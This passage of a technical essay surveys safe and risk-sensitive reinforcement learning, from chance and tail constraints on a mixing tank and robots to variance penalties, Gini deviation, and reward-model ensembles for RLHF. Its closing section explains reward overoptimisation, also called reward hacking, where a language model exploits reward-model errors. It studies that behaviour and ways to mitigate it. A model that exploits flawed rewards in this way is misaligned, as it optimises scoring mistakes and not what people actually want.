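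A safer plan sets the outflow to 0.9 for the first four steps. The average level after those steps is 0.70, and the chance of being above the ceiling then drops to about 0.5%. (This leaves the tank emptier when the dry spell comes, so a good plan would also reduce the outflow later.) The penalty for the four steps is 4 × 0.1² = 0.04, so the return is −0.04. This return also has no variance, because the reward depends only on a schedule the controller fixed in advance. A variance penalty therefore subtracts nothing from either plan, and the more dangerous one scores 0.04 higher whatever β is. CVaR of the return gives the same ranking, since the worst 10% of returns are 0 for the dangerous plan and −0.04 for the safer one.

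A controller that monitors the level does worse on this score. It opens the outlet when the tank is filling and otherwise leaves it at 0.8, so its return depends on the random inflow and has some variance. The penalty therefore applies to the controller that responds to danger but not to the one that ignores the level.

Geibel and Wysotzki checked this with an algorithm by Ralph Neuneier and Oliver Mihatsch, which has a setting that runs from risk-seeking to risk-averse. Changing the setting did not change what the algorithm learned. It found the constant outflow of 0.8, whose best and worst returns are both 0.

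They also compared their method with a solution that Pu Li and colleagues worked out in 2002 from a known model of the inflow. Each figure below is the average total squared deviation from 0.8, so lower is better.

| Method | Up to 20% of runs may break the limits | Up to 10% may |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, fixed schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, reacts to the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

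The learned controller that reacts to the level is clearly the best, but it uses information that a fixed schedule can't. Of the two fixed schedules, the learned one is better at 20% and worse at 10%. The main advantage of learning is that it needs only samples of the inflow, while the older method requires linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows.

### Would a large penalty do the same job?

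An obvious objection is that the reward was badly designed. If it subtracted 1,000 points whenever the tank left its range, an ordinary agent would avoid errors without a second score.

Geibel and Wysotzki accept that an optimal policy would then generally avoid error states. But they object that nobody knows how large the remaining risk is after choosing a penalty, and that a user may want to cap that risk directly. They also find it inappropriate to include the cost of an explosion in a chemical plant's return, which represents its yield, when human lives are at stake.

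Their own mathematics partly supports the objection, though. If the return and the risk have the same discount factor, maximising ξ × return − risk is equivalent to maximising the return with a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. At ξ = 0.64, the penalty would be about 1.56, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The tank meets this condition because neither the return nor the risk is discounted there. The grid world doesn't, since it discounts only the return, but their algorithm arrived at the same grid policy when they also discounted the risk during learning.

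However, discounting understates the risk. With a factor of 0.9, an error ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore suggest learning with the discounted risk and checking the undiscounted risk against the threshold.

Every weight therefore has a matching penalty, and the disagreement is about who has to find it. Suppose a delivery robot can take a slow route with a return of 5 and no accidents, or a fast route with a return of 10 and a 2% chance of an accident. With an accident penalty of P, the fast route scores 10 − 0.02P, so the robot takes it whenever P is below 250. A penalty of 300 keeps it on the slow route. If the firm later doubles all its delivery rewards but leaves the penalty at 300, the fast route scores 20 − 0.02 × 300 = 14 and the slow route scores 10, so the robot takes the fast route. A 1% ceiling on the chance of an accident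 excludes the fast route both before and after the change.

Most current methods let the algorithm find the penalty by adjusting the weight described earlier, called a multiplier. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe it as the penalty for violating the constraint. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, explain that the designer can set an acceptable limit for the constraint in advance instead of tuning the weights by hand.

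A constraint can also have a solution that is never the single best choice under any penalty. If the robot tosses a coin each day to choose its route, it earns 7.5 on average with a risk of exactly 1%. No penalty makes the coin toss better than both routes, and only a penalty of exactly 250 makes it as good. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy under constraints may have to randomise. It is doubtful that anyone should want this, because on half of all days the robot takes a route with twice the permitted risk. Geibel and Wysotzki restrict their algorithm to policies that don't randomise, partly to keep the agent predictable.

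### From average cost to the worst episodes

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) classifies Geibel and Wysotzki's type of constraint as a joint chance constraint and calls it quite challenging to solve directly. A more popular constraint limits the expected total cost, which can build up over many steps without ending the episode.

The chance of visiting an unsafe state is never higher than the expected number of visits, so limiting expected visits to 0.01 also limits the chance of a visit to 1%. But the limit on expected visits can be much stricter than necessary. If 1% of episodes enter an unsafe state and stay there for ten steps, the expected number of visits is 0.1, ten times the limit. In the tank the two limits are the same, because an error ends the run and so can happen only once. Wachi and colleagues also mention limits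 on the variance of the return, but they don't include these in their theory and describe them as particularly useful in finance.

A limit on average cost permits some very bad episodes when the limit is larger than the cost of a single violation. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. These costs match the lottery ticket's payoffs, except that here the numbers measure harm.

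*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives an even smaller example. An agent has two steps, and each move earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. The limit on expected cost is 1.95. If the agent moves with probability 0.9 at each step, its expected cost is 1.8, which is within the limit. But it moves twice with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and then its actual cost is 2, which is above 1.95.

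Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, replaces the average cost with its CVaR, which for costs is the average over the most expensive episodes. To calculate it cheaply they assume that the total cost is normally distributed, so the agent only has to estimate its mean and variance. They tested it on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal while avoiding hazardous areas, with a cost limit of 15:

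| Agent | Average cost | Average cost in the worst 10% | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Limit on average cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| Limit on the worst 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The limit on average cost kept the average within bounds but left a worse tail than no limit. Most episodes became safe, and a few became extremely dangerous. The figures come from 300 test runs over only three trained agents of each kind, so the exact sizes may not hold for other agents. The agent that met the tail limit had the lowest return of the three.

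More recent work has mostly kept the tail constraint and changed how the agent learns to satisfy it. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) both limit the CVaR of the total cost. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) use the construction that repaired the mean-variance score earlier, in which a person takes a sure amount and values the rest with a utility function. They prove that, under certain conditions, the version with multipliers has the same solution as the original constrained problem, and they say that earlier work on CVaR limits had not shown this.

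Lee and colleagues, however, apply the risk measure to individual steps, which gives a different kind of protection from applying it to whole episodes. In episodes of 1,000 steps, one policy might spend 10 steps in a hazard every time, while another spends 100 steps there in every tenth episode and none in the rest. Without discounting, 1% of all steps are hazardous under both policies, so a measure of single steps can't distinguish them. A measure of whole episodes can, because the worst 10% of episodes each contain 10 hazardous steps under the first policy and 100 under the second.

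Tetteh and Fleming asked how often standard methods leave a tail of high-cost episodes and whether anything can be done about it. They ran five common algorithms, all of which limit average cost, on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. The worst 10% of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Even the average cost was over budget in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task they report. The ninth had an average cost of 19, but it earned almost no reward, and its worst 10% of episodes had a cost of 139.

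They then tried four kinds of stricter constraint, including two aimed at the tail, on navigation among dense hazards. Stricter constraints brought the return closer to zero, while the cost of the worst 10% stayed above about 130. But on simulated running robots with a speed limit, several methods brought the tail within the budget and kept a good return on the two tasks that began with the worst tails. One of these methods was an ordinary limit on average cost, set lower than the real budget. This fits a remark in *BCPPO* (2026) that limits on the average can improve the tail indirectly.

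Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. A running robot, for example, can slow down a little and still run. In the navigation tasks, safe episodes either earned little or were too rare. The hazards may lie where the robot has to go, though the experiments don't establish the cause. If so, a better risk measure won't help much, and someone has to change the task or the robot.

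### When the variance of cost is a warning

Variance belongs in this story once it is the variance of the cost. Cantelli's inequality says that a cost with mean μ and standard deviation σ reaches a limit ℓ above the mean with probability at most

σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

Cantelli's inequality is a sharper, one-sided version of the inequality behind Roy's safety-first rule. With a mean cost of 10 and a limit of 25, the gap is 15. If the standard deviation is 3, the probability that the cost reaches the limit is at most 9 / (9 + 225) = 3.8%. Raising the standard deviation to 10 without changing the mean raises this bound to 100 / (100 + 225) = 30.8%.

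The mean and standard deviation alone cannot give a tighter bound than 30.8%. A policy whose cost is 25, the limit, in 30.8% of episodes and 3.3 in the rest has a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 10.

High variance is better evidence of danger for costs than for returns because costs can't fall below zero. If the mean cost is 10, no episode can be more than 10 below it, so episodes below the mean contribute less than 100 to the variance. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, the variance is 900, and episodes above the mean contribute 810 of that. Returns generally have no such limit in either direction, so their variance may come from either side of the mean.

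The bound can still be far too high. It gives 80% for the same example, although only 10% of episodes exceed the limit. The mean alone gives a tighter bound of 40%, because non-negative costs that average 10 can't reach 25 more often than that. The variance also has to be interpreted together with the mean. The tank's error signal has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 if the tank overflows in 30% of runs, but the variance is 0 again if it overflows every time.

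*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) turns the inequality into a constraint. Its method, Canary, requires the limit to be at least seven standard deviations above the mean cost to keep the chance of exceeding the limit below 2%. Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with several other methods on a walking robot with a limited battery, a navigation task and a small frozen lake with icy tiles, training each method 30 times per task.

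| Task | Constraint | Episodes over the limit | Training runs that met the 2% target | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | Cantelli | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| Walking robot | CVaR | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| Walking robot | none | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| Navigation | Cantelli | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| Navigation | CVaR | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Navigation | none | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| Frozen lake | Cantelli | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
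| Frozen lake | CVaR | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| Frozen lake | none | 30.8% | 0% | 1.0 |

The CVaR rows show the better of the two CVaR methods tested. Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task but gave up considerable reward. On navigation, it was no more reliable than the CVaR method and earned less.

Tangri and Calliess attribute part of Canary's reliability to its use of the mean and variance of the cost, which are estimated from every episode with any cost in it. Estimates of a 2% violation rate or of CVaR depend on only the few worst episodes in a batch. They criticize methods that score only whether a violation occurred, including Geibel and Wysotzki's, for this reason. But the advantage exists only when costs are common. In the tank, the signal is 0 in every run without an error, so the mean and variance depend on as few informative runs as the violation rate does.

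The inequality didn't guarantee the result, either. Every training run on the walking and navigation tasks ended with the seven-standard-deviation requirement unmet. The typical gap was 6.1 standard deviations for the walking robot and 5.0 for navigation. Violations were still below 2% in most of those runs because the bound allows for the worst possible distribution, and the real one was milder.

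The cost distribution had a far heavier tail than a normal distribution. At those distances, a normal curve predicts violation rates of around one in a billion and one in ten million. The real rates were about two million and thirty thousand times higher, respectively. This is a serious problem for the assumption that Yang and colleagues made in 2021. A designer who knows only the mean and variance of the cost is safer using Cantelli's conservative bound than a normal curve.

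### Who decides what counts as an error?

The designer decides which states count as errors, and the algorithm cannot detect a danger that the designer left out. In the grid world, Geibel and Wysotzki chose two edges to treat as dangerous. In the tank, they based the error states on operating limits taken from Li and colleagues.

In their tank experiments, the lowest risk the controller could reach depended heavily on the list. In the version described so far, only the level can cause an error, and the controller that reacted to it could avoid errors in practically every test run. When they added limits on the concentrations of the two substances and kept the same distribution for the total inflow, the lowest risk their algorithm could reach was 6.2%. A plant manager who had tested only the level would have believed that the tank could run without errors.

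A list of error states also treats everything on it as equally bad. A level of 0.76 counts the same as a flood, and nothing after the first violation counts. Costs that add up over time allow for degrees of harm, but someone has to choose how much total cost to allow. Tetteh and Fleming allow 25 units per 1,000-step episode, whether the cost comes from a simulated robot crossing a hazard or from one running too fast. Using the same limit is convenient for comparing algorithms, but it is a poor guide to how much of either behavior would be acceptable in a factory.

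Wachi and colleagues describe some ways to avoid listing every danger by hand. Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed in 2012 that an agent should always be able to get back to its safe starting state, which rules out irreversible mistakes without naming them. A robot that follows this rule could still hit a bystander on the way back. Other researchers write constraints in formal logic or in ordinary language.

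Under any definition, someone also has to set the threshold. In the comparison with Li and colleagues, up to 10% or 20% of runs could break the limits. Those rates may be tolerable if the only consequence is a poor batch, but people living next to a chemical plant would be unlikely to accept them for an explosion.

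## A variance-averse agent that throws away its winnings

The tank's controller earned the best possible return while ignoring a danger. A variance penalty can also cause the opposite mistake and lead an agent that faces no danger to give up part of its return. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) warn that a decision maker who is unexpectedly lucky early on may seek losses later to keep the variance of the total reward small. One of their proofs contains a two-step example.

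### Declining a free reward

The agent can stop immediately with 0 or flip a fair coin that pays 0 or 1. After the flip, it chooses between a sure 0 and a sure 1. Its goal is to maximize expected return while keeping the variance of the return at zero.

| Plan | Total if the coin pays 0 | Total if the coin pays 1 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | no flip | no flip | 0 | 0 |
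| Flip, then always take the 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Flip, then take the 1 only after a 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third plan is the best of those with zero variance. It has an agent that has just won 1 turn down another 1 that it would lose nothing by taking. Always taking the 1 is never worse and is better half the time, so the plan violates dominance, as in the lottery ticket example, but over two steps.

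Mannor and Tsitsiklis use the example to prove that an agent can do better if it keeps track of its past rewards. An agent that couldn't keep track would have to stop at once with 0, because any flip would leave some variance in the total. Keeping track raises its return from 0 to 1, and the objective prevents it from earning more.

A large enough penalty has the same effect as the strict limit. Always taking the 1 scores 1.5 − 0.25β and declining it after a win scores 1, so the agent declines when β is above 2. If every amount in the example is c instead of 1, it declines when c is above 2/β, which is 100 for the β of 0.02 used for the lottery ticket. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on the unit used to count reward. With amounts of $5, it takes the free reward after a win if the designer counts in dollars but refuses it if she counts in cents.

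### Why planning one step at a time fails

Most reinforcement learning relies on Bellman's principle of optimality: whatever has happened so far, the rest of the best plan is also the best plan from here on. An agent can therefore work backwards from the last step and store a single value for each state.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that the principle doesn't hold for mean and variance. Suppose the coin has just yielded 1, and the agent must choose between a sure 1 and a sure 0. Neither option has any variance from here on, so an agent that planned afresh would take the 1. Under the original plan, the agent takes the 0 because of what would have happened if the coin had yielded 0.

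The variance of the total is the average variance that remains after the flip plus the variance between the expected totals of the two branches. The first part is zero under every plan in the table. Declining the reward removes the second part by making both branches end at 1. Once the coin has landed, only one branch is possible, so declining the reward no longer reduces variance.

An agent that replans at every step therefore takes the reward, while one that sticks to its original plan declines it. Methods that score a policy by the mean and variance of total reward per episode push the agent towards the original plan, because they compare totals across all the ways an episode could have gone.

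The loss of Bellman's principle also makes the problem computationally hard. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that deciding whether any policy reaches a given mean without exceeding a given variance is NP-hard. Even deciding whether the variance can be zero is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

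In the proof, each episode has a 50% chance of ending immediately with a return of 0. Otherwise the agent passes a series of stops, and at each one it must either gain or lose a whole number fixed for that stop. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel exactly. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 8, the agent can gain 3 and 5 and lose 8. Finding such a split for hundreds of very large numbers is a classic hard problem.

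This result concerns the worst case. When rewards are small whole numbers and the agent tracks its total reward, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give one algorithm that answers the zero-variance question in reasonable time and another that approximates the best trade-off between mean and variance. If the agent's choices can depend only on the current state and the time, finding a zero-variance policy remains hard even with small numbers.

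### Good days and bad days

In the coin example, the agent's past luck leads it to waste money. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which past luck plays no part. At each step the world is in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, whatever the agent did before. The agent observes the state and then chooses an action with a known reward:

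| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Action 2 | 4 | 8 |

The obvious policy takes 4 in state 1 and 10 in state 2. Its mean reward is 7, and each reward is 3 away from the mean, so the variance is 9. A policy that always chooses action 2 earns 4 or 8, with a mean of 6 and a variance of 4. With a variance penalty β, the two policies score 7 − 9β and 6 − 4β, which are equal at β = 0.2. If β is any larger, the agent prefers the second policy and takes 8 in state 2 instead of 10.

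The states are independent from step to step, so over 100 steps the mean and variance of each total are 100 times larger, and the threshold is still 0.2. The agent gives up about 100 points out of 700.

The total reward is uncertain because nobody knows in advance how many good steps there will be. Over 100 steps, its standard deviation is 30 under the obvious policy and 20 under the other, but the other policy reduces the spread only by earning less on good steps. For any sequence of states, the obvious policy earns at least as much.

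Vadori and colleagues then add noise to action 2, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Always choosing action 1 earns 2 or 10, which has a mean of 6 and a variance of 16. Always choosing action 2 also has a mean of 6, and its variance is 4 + σ². The noisy policy therefore has the lower variance whenever σ² is below 12, or σ below about 3.5. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite order, but its appendix agrees with this calculation.)

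With σ = 3 and normally distributed noise, the noisy policy has a variance of 13, compared with 16 for action 1. Yet action 1 always yields at least 2, while the noisy policy yields less than 2 on about 14% of steps and a negative reward on about 5%. Vadori and colleagues conclude that variance fails to capture the true risk, which is the noise.

This is convincing for a single step but less so for a long series. Over 100 steps, both policies have a mean total of 600, with a standard deviation of 40 for action 1 and 36 for the noisy policy. Action 1's guaranteed minimum of 200 hardly matters, because the total gets that low only if all 100 steps are bad. The total falls below 500 about 0.6% of the time under action 1 and 0.3% under the noisy policy. Someone who cares only about the total can therefore reasonably choose the noisy policy for its lower variance, but action 1 is the better choice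 for anyone whom a single bad step could ruin.

### Penalising only the surprises

Vadori and colleagues propose splitting each reward into a part the agent could predict when it acted and a part it could not. Suppose the noisy policy earns 8.5 in state 2. Of this, 6 is the average over both states, 2 comes from being in the better state, and 0.5 is noise. The agent already knew about the 2 when it chose its action, so only the 0.5 is a surprise. They penalise only the variance of the surprises, which they call the chaotic variance.

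Without noise, the obvious policy in the two-state example produces no surprises, so it is optimal however large the penalty is. Adding noise gives action 2 a penalty proportional to σ².

The change also fixes step-by-step planning, at least when the agent doesn't discount later rewards. Surprises at different steps are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. The agent can therefore subtract a penalty for each step's variance from that step's reward. In the coin example, the flip adds 0.25 to the variance whatever the agent does next. Declining the free reward no longer reduces the penalty, so the agent takes it.

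The experiment compared the two penalties on a simulated portfolio. The agent had five units to divide between a stock, a risk-free asset and cash, over 20 steps. The stock and the risk-free asset had the same average return, which was 0.2, 0.6 or 1.0 per unit depending on the state of the market, but the stock's return was noisy. Holding more stock made the market more likely to move to its most volatile state, which also had the highest returns.

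With no penalty, the agent bought stock to reach that state. As Vadori and colleagues raised the penalty on surprises, it moved its money from the stock to the risk-free asset. Under the ordinary variance penalty, it moved more and more into cash and its average return shrank towards zero. It gave up the risk-free asset's guaranteed gain because the size of that gain varies with the market. Five units earn 1, 3 or 5 per step, while cash always returns 0.

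This approach can miss a danger that has become predictable by the time it does harm. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward, but leads with probability 0.9 to a state with a certain reward of 20 and with probability 0.1 to a state with a certain reward of −80. This is the mirror image of the lottery ticket, delayed by one step. The reward is certain once the agent knows its state, so the chaotic variance is zero. It would be 900 if the action gave the same rewards immediately. The agent chose the gamble in both cases. Vadori and colleagues leave delayed rewards to future work.

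The paper's grid-world test didn't have this problem. The robot had a 50% chance of moving in a random direction, and slipping onto a bad square immediately cost it 6 or 20 points. With a larger variance penalty, the robot kept further from the 20-point loss and accepted the 6-point loss instead.

### Penalising the variance of each step

Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, penalise reward volatility, which is the variance of single rewards pooled over all the steps the agent takes. They do this mainly because investors often judge interim results. A bank that monitors its trading positions daily may object to large swings even if they cancel out by the end of the year.

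In their illustration, the agent chooses between two loops with no randomness. In the first, it loses a small amount and then wins it back. In the second, it does the same with an amount ten times as large. Both loops have a return of 0 with no variance, but the second has 100 times the reward volatility. If the second loop paid a tiny amount more, an agent that penalised return variance would always choose it, however large the swings.

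Reward volatility can also be broken down by time step, so Bellman-style planning works again. Bisi and colleagues used this to adapt a training method that limits how much each update can change the policy. In its exact form, the method guarantees that no update makes the score worse. On a simulated portfolio, a simpler version reached almost the same trade-offs between mean return and return variance as the older algorithm by Tamar and colleagues, and better trade-offs between mean return and reward volatility. When they trained agents to trade the S&P 500 on daily prices from the 1980s to 2019, their main method earned more at the same levels of volatility than one that applied an exponential utility to each reward.

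Like the per-step limits that Lee and colleagues use, this measure does not account for correlation between steps. If an agent wins or loses 1 at each of 100 steps, the variance of a single reward is 1 whether each step has its own coin toss or one toss decides them all. But the standard deviation of the total is 10 with separate tosses and 100 with a single toss.

Bisi and colleagues prove that the variance of the return is at most the reward volatility divided by (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. Low volatility therefore guarantees low return variance, but with γ = 0.99 the return variance can be up to 10,000 times the volatility. It reaches this limit when a single coin flip determines every reward. When high and low rewards cancel out, an agent that relies on the bound gives up reward for much more steadiness than it needs.

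Penalizing per-step variance can also lead an agent to avoid a reward. Luo and colleagues tested this in the maze with one random square. The agent loses 1 point per move, and the safe path takes ten moves before the agent collects the goal reward. Raising that reward from 10 to 20 raises the per-step variance from 10 to about 36, although the path is still risk-free.

They then trained an agent with a method by Shangtong Zhang, Bo Liu and Shimon Whiteson. It replaces each reward r with

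r − λr² + 2λry,

where λ is the size of the penalty and y is the average reward per step under the current policy. Luo and colleagues set λ to 0.2, and y starts near −0.1 because an untrained agent wanders around losing points.

| Goal reward | Goal reward after the change | Return from the safe path | Return from never reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −61 | −70 | −95 |
| 40 | −282 | −289 | −95 |

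With a goal reward of 20, the agent still goes to the goal because wandering for the full 100 steps would score lower. Doubling the reward to 40 makes the agent avoid the goal, even though the reward carries no risk, just as a bigger prize lowered the lottery ticket's score.

### Gini deviation

Luo and colleagues suggest replacing variance with Gini deviation, which is half the average absolute difference between two independent draws from the same distribution. Variance is half the average squared difference. Two draws from the lottery ticket differ with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and when they differ, they differ by 100. The Gini deviation is therefore 0.5 × 0.18 × 100 = 9. It is also 9 for the mirror image, so Gini deviation, like variance, can't distinguish an upside from a downside.

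Its advantage is that, unlike variance, it grows in proportion to the stakes, so the choice of currency no longer affects the decision.

It can also rule out the dominance violation. A formula in the paper expresses Gini deviation as a weighted average over the outcomes ranked from worst to best. Subtracting λ times the Gini deviation from the mean gives the outcome at rank α, where α runs from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, a weight of

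1 − λ(2α − 1).

When λ is at most 1, no weight is negative, so improving an outcome can never lower the score. At λ = 1, the score is the average of the worse of two independent draws, which is 1 for both the ticket and its mirror image. Above 1, the best outcomes get negative weight, so improving them lowers the score. In the maze, Luo and colleagues set λ to 1.2, which gives negative weight to roughly the best 8% of outcomes. The ticket then scores 10 − 1.2 × 9 = −0.8, so the agent would rather have nothing.

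The experiments mostly test whether the agent can learn at all. In the maze, the random square gives a reward of −15, −1 or 13, with an average of −1 like any other square. Raising the goal reward from 20 to 40 made three methods based on return variance do worse, although the variance of the safe path was still zero. All three methods estimate the average squared return, and that estimate becomes unstable when returns are large. Dividing every reward by ten doesn't solve this, because it shrinks the variance more than the mean and so changes the trade-off.

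In the second test, a simulated spacecraft earned 100 points for landing. Landing on the right added noise with a standard deviation of 90, so a risk-averse agent should land on the left. The three return-variance methods did not learn a reasonable policy, and the per-step method never learned to land because its penalty made the 100-point reward negative. The Gini agent landed on the left more often than an agent with no risk penalty and earned a similar average return.

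The per-step method did well when Luo and colleagues gave three simulated robots a fixed noisy region to avoid. It failed in two further tests where the noise weakened as the robot moved forward, so the robot had to travel through noise to escape it. Only the Gini agent clearly learned to move forward in those tests.

Two things limit these results as evidence about safety. The noise was always symmetric around its mean, so no test involved a choice between a rare gain and a rare loss. The Gini method also needs a batch of complete episodes for each round of updates, 50 in the maze and 30 for the spacecraft, while some competing methods updated after every episode or every step.

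### Comparing the repairs

The two small examples show what each penalty changes. The table gives the penalty size at which the agent makes each mistake. The two-state example is played for one step, without noise. The sizes can't be compared between rows because the penalties apply to different quantities.

| Penalised quantity | Declines the free reward after a win | Refuses to flip the coin | Takes 8 instead of 10 |
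|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the return | above 2 | never | above 0.2 |
| Variance of each step's reward | never | above 4 | above 0.2 |
| Variance of the surprises | never | above 6 | never |
| Gini deviation of the return | above 2 | never | above 2 |

The per-step penalty fixes the first mistake because a lucky agent that declines the reward gets a 1 and then a 0, which is less even than two 1s. It doesn't help in the two-state example, where 4 and 8 are still closer together than 4 and 10.

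Penalising per-step variance or the variance of the surprises leads to a new mistake, shown in the middle column. If the penalty is large enough, the agent refuses the coin and ends with 0, although flipping would guarantee it at least 1. An agent that penalises the variance of the return never does this, because it can flip and then even out the result. Of the four measures, only Gini deviation avoids all three mistakes throughout a range of penalties that a designer can state in advance. That range is 0 to 1, whatever the stakes.

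### When evening out is the right thing to do

In some applications, people want the behaviour in the coin example. Mannor and Tsitsiklis mention a manufacturing process that deposits material on a surface, where the maker wants to deposit as much as possible but keep the components alike. Suppose the first pass leaves a layer of 0 or 1 micrometres and a second pass can add 1. A controller that skips the second pass whenever the first one worked gives every component a layer of 1 micrometre. Always running the second pass gives a thicker layer on average, but half the components end up with 1 micrometre and half with 2.

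The superconductor manufacturing in Panda and colleagues' case study is a real process of this kind, and its steadier output was a benefit in itself. An unusually good superconductor can be a problem for a buyer who has designed a product around the usual one. An extra dollar doesn't cause its owner any such problem, so the case for penalising variance in manufacturing doesn't carry over to money.

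Even in a factory, variance is often a substitute for a target that nobody has written down. If the buyer wants a thickness of c, the average squared error is

variance + (mean − c)².

When c is known, the maker can put the squared error directly into the reward. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that adding the running total to the state handles problems based on a utility of the total, and the same method works here. This reward also removes the conflict between planning ahead and replanning. A controller with a target of 1 that finds a layer of 1 after the first pass will skip the second pass even if it replans, because more material would make the component worse.

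### Spread in a fixed set of data

High variance is also a reason for caution when an agent learns offline, meaning from a fixed record of past decisions that it can't add to. If the record has only a few results from a noisy action, the agent can't estimate that action's average reliably.

Suppose the record contains four trials of each of 21 actions. Twenty noisy actions are worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 10 per trial, and one steady action is worth 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The average of four trials has a standard error of 10/√4 = 5 for each noisy action and 0.5 for the steady one. The highest average among the noisy actions will be about 14 by luck, so an agent that picks the highest average almost never picks the steady action, even though it is the best one. If the agent first subtracts three standard errors from every average, it picks the steady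 action about 96% of the time (assuming normally distributed results and known standard deviations).

This penalty applies to ignorance variance, so it shrinks as data accumulate. With 10,000 trials of each action, the standard error for a noisy action is only 0.1. A penalty on the variance of the return would be as large after 10,000 trials as after four, and would still count against a noisy action known from the data to be the best.

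## Reward models that disagree about the same answer

An agent that learns from a fixed record should be wary of a high average based on a few noisy results. Developers of language models face a similar problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model to score any answer by how much people would like it. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

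Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, give the usual formula that links scores to preferences:

chance that people prefer answer 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(score of answer 2 − score of answer 1)).

An answer that leads by 1 point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 3 points wins 95%. These percentages depend only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

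The reward model learns to approximate human judgement, and it makes mistakes. Developers train it on far less data than they use for the language model, and randomness in training also affects its scores. Two reward models trained in the same way can therefore score the same answer differently.

Training tends to steer the language model towards these mistakes. Suppose it can give 1,000 different answers, all worth 5, and the reward model's error on each answer has a standard deviation of 2. The highest score will be about 11.5, of which 6.5 is error. Because the answers are all equally good, a language model that learns to prefer the top-scoring one has learned nothing about what people like. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

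Averaging five reward models with independent errors would lower the highest score to about 7.9. But if all five overrate long answers, the average does too.

### Which part of the variance is meant

The law of total variance separates ignorance from chance. If M stands for the unknown truth about how the world works and Y for the outcome, then

variance of Y = average of (variance of Y given M) + variance of (mean of Y given M).

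For the coin with an unknown bias, the first term was the 0.16 from chance and the second was the 0.09 from ignorance.

A reward model usually returns a single number for an answer, so there is no spread within each model and the first term is zero. Disagreement between reward models belongs to the second term. This disagreement is only an estimate of ignorance, because models trained on the same comparisons can give the same wrong score.

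### Five scores and three rules

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, describe three ways to combine the scores of several reward models, known together as an ensemble. The developer can take the mean, take the lowest score, or take the mean and subtract λ times the variance. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, use only the last two, which they regard as more effective. With five reward models and λ = 0.3, the rules give:

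| Scores for one answer | Mean | Variance | Mean − 0.3 × variance | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 10, 10, 10, 4, 1 | 7 | 14.4 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 12 | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 7 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 2 | 6 | 4 | 4.8 | 2 |

The second answer is suspicious because three of the reward models give it very high scores and the other two don't. Its mean score is still as high as that of the answer they all agree on. Either penalizing variance or using the lowest score instead of the mean ranks it much lower.

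The third answer's final score is 6.8, although no model rates it below 7. This is the same dominance problem as with the lottery ticket. Once the fifth model's score is above about 9.1, raising it further lowers the final score, which falls below 7 when the fifth model's score passes about 11.2. The penalty is 1.2 for both the third and fourth answers, just as it was equal for the ticket and its mirror image.

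There is some reason to distrust the 12. A lottery payoff of 100 is real money, while a lone score of 12 may be an error that training exploits. Coste and colleagues warn that when scores are averaged, one faulty model that overestimates is enough for the language model to exploit. But this only justifies ignoring the 12, as the lowest-score rule does. Going below 7 requires a further assumption, that disagreement marks an unfamiliar kind of answer that all five models may overrate. That may be true, but the five scores don't establish it.

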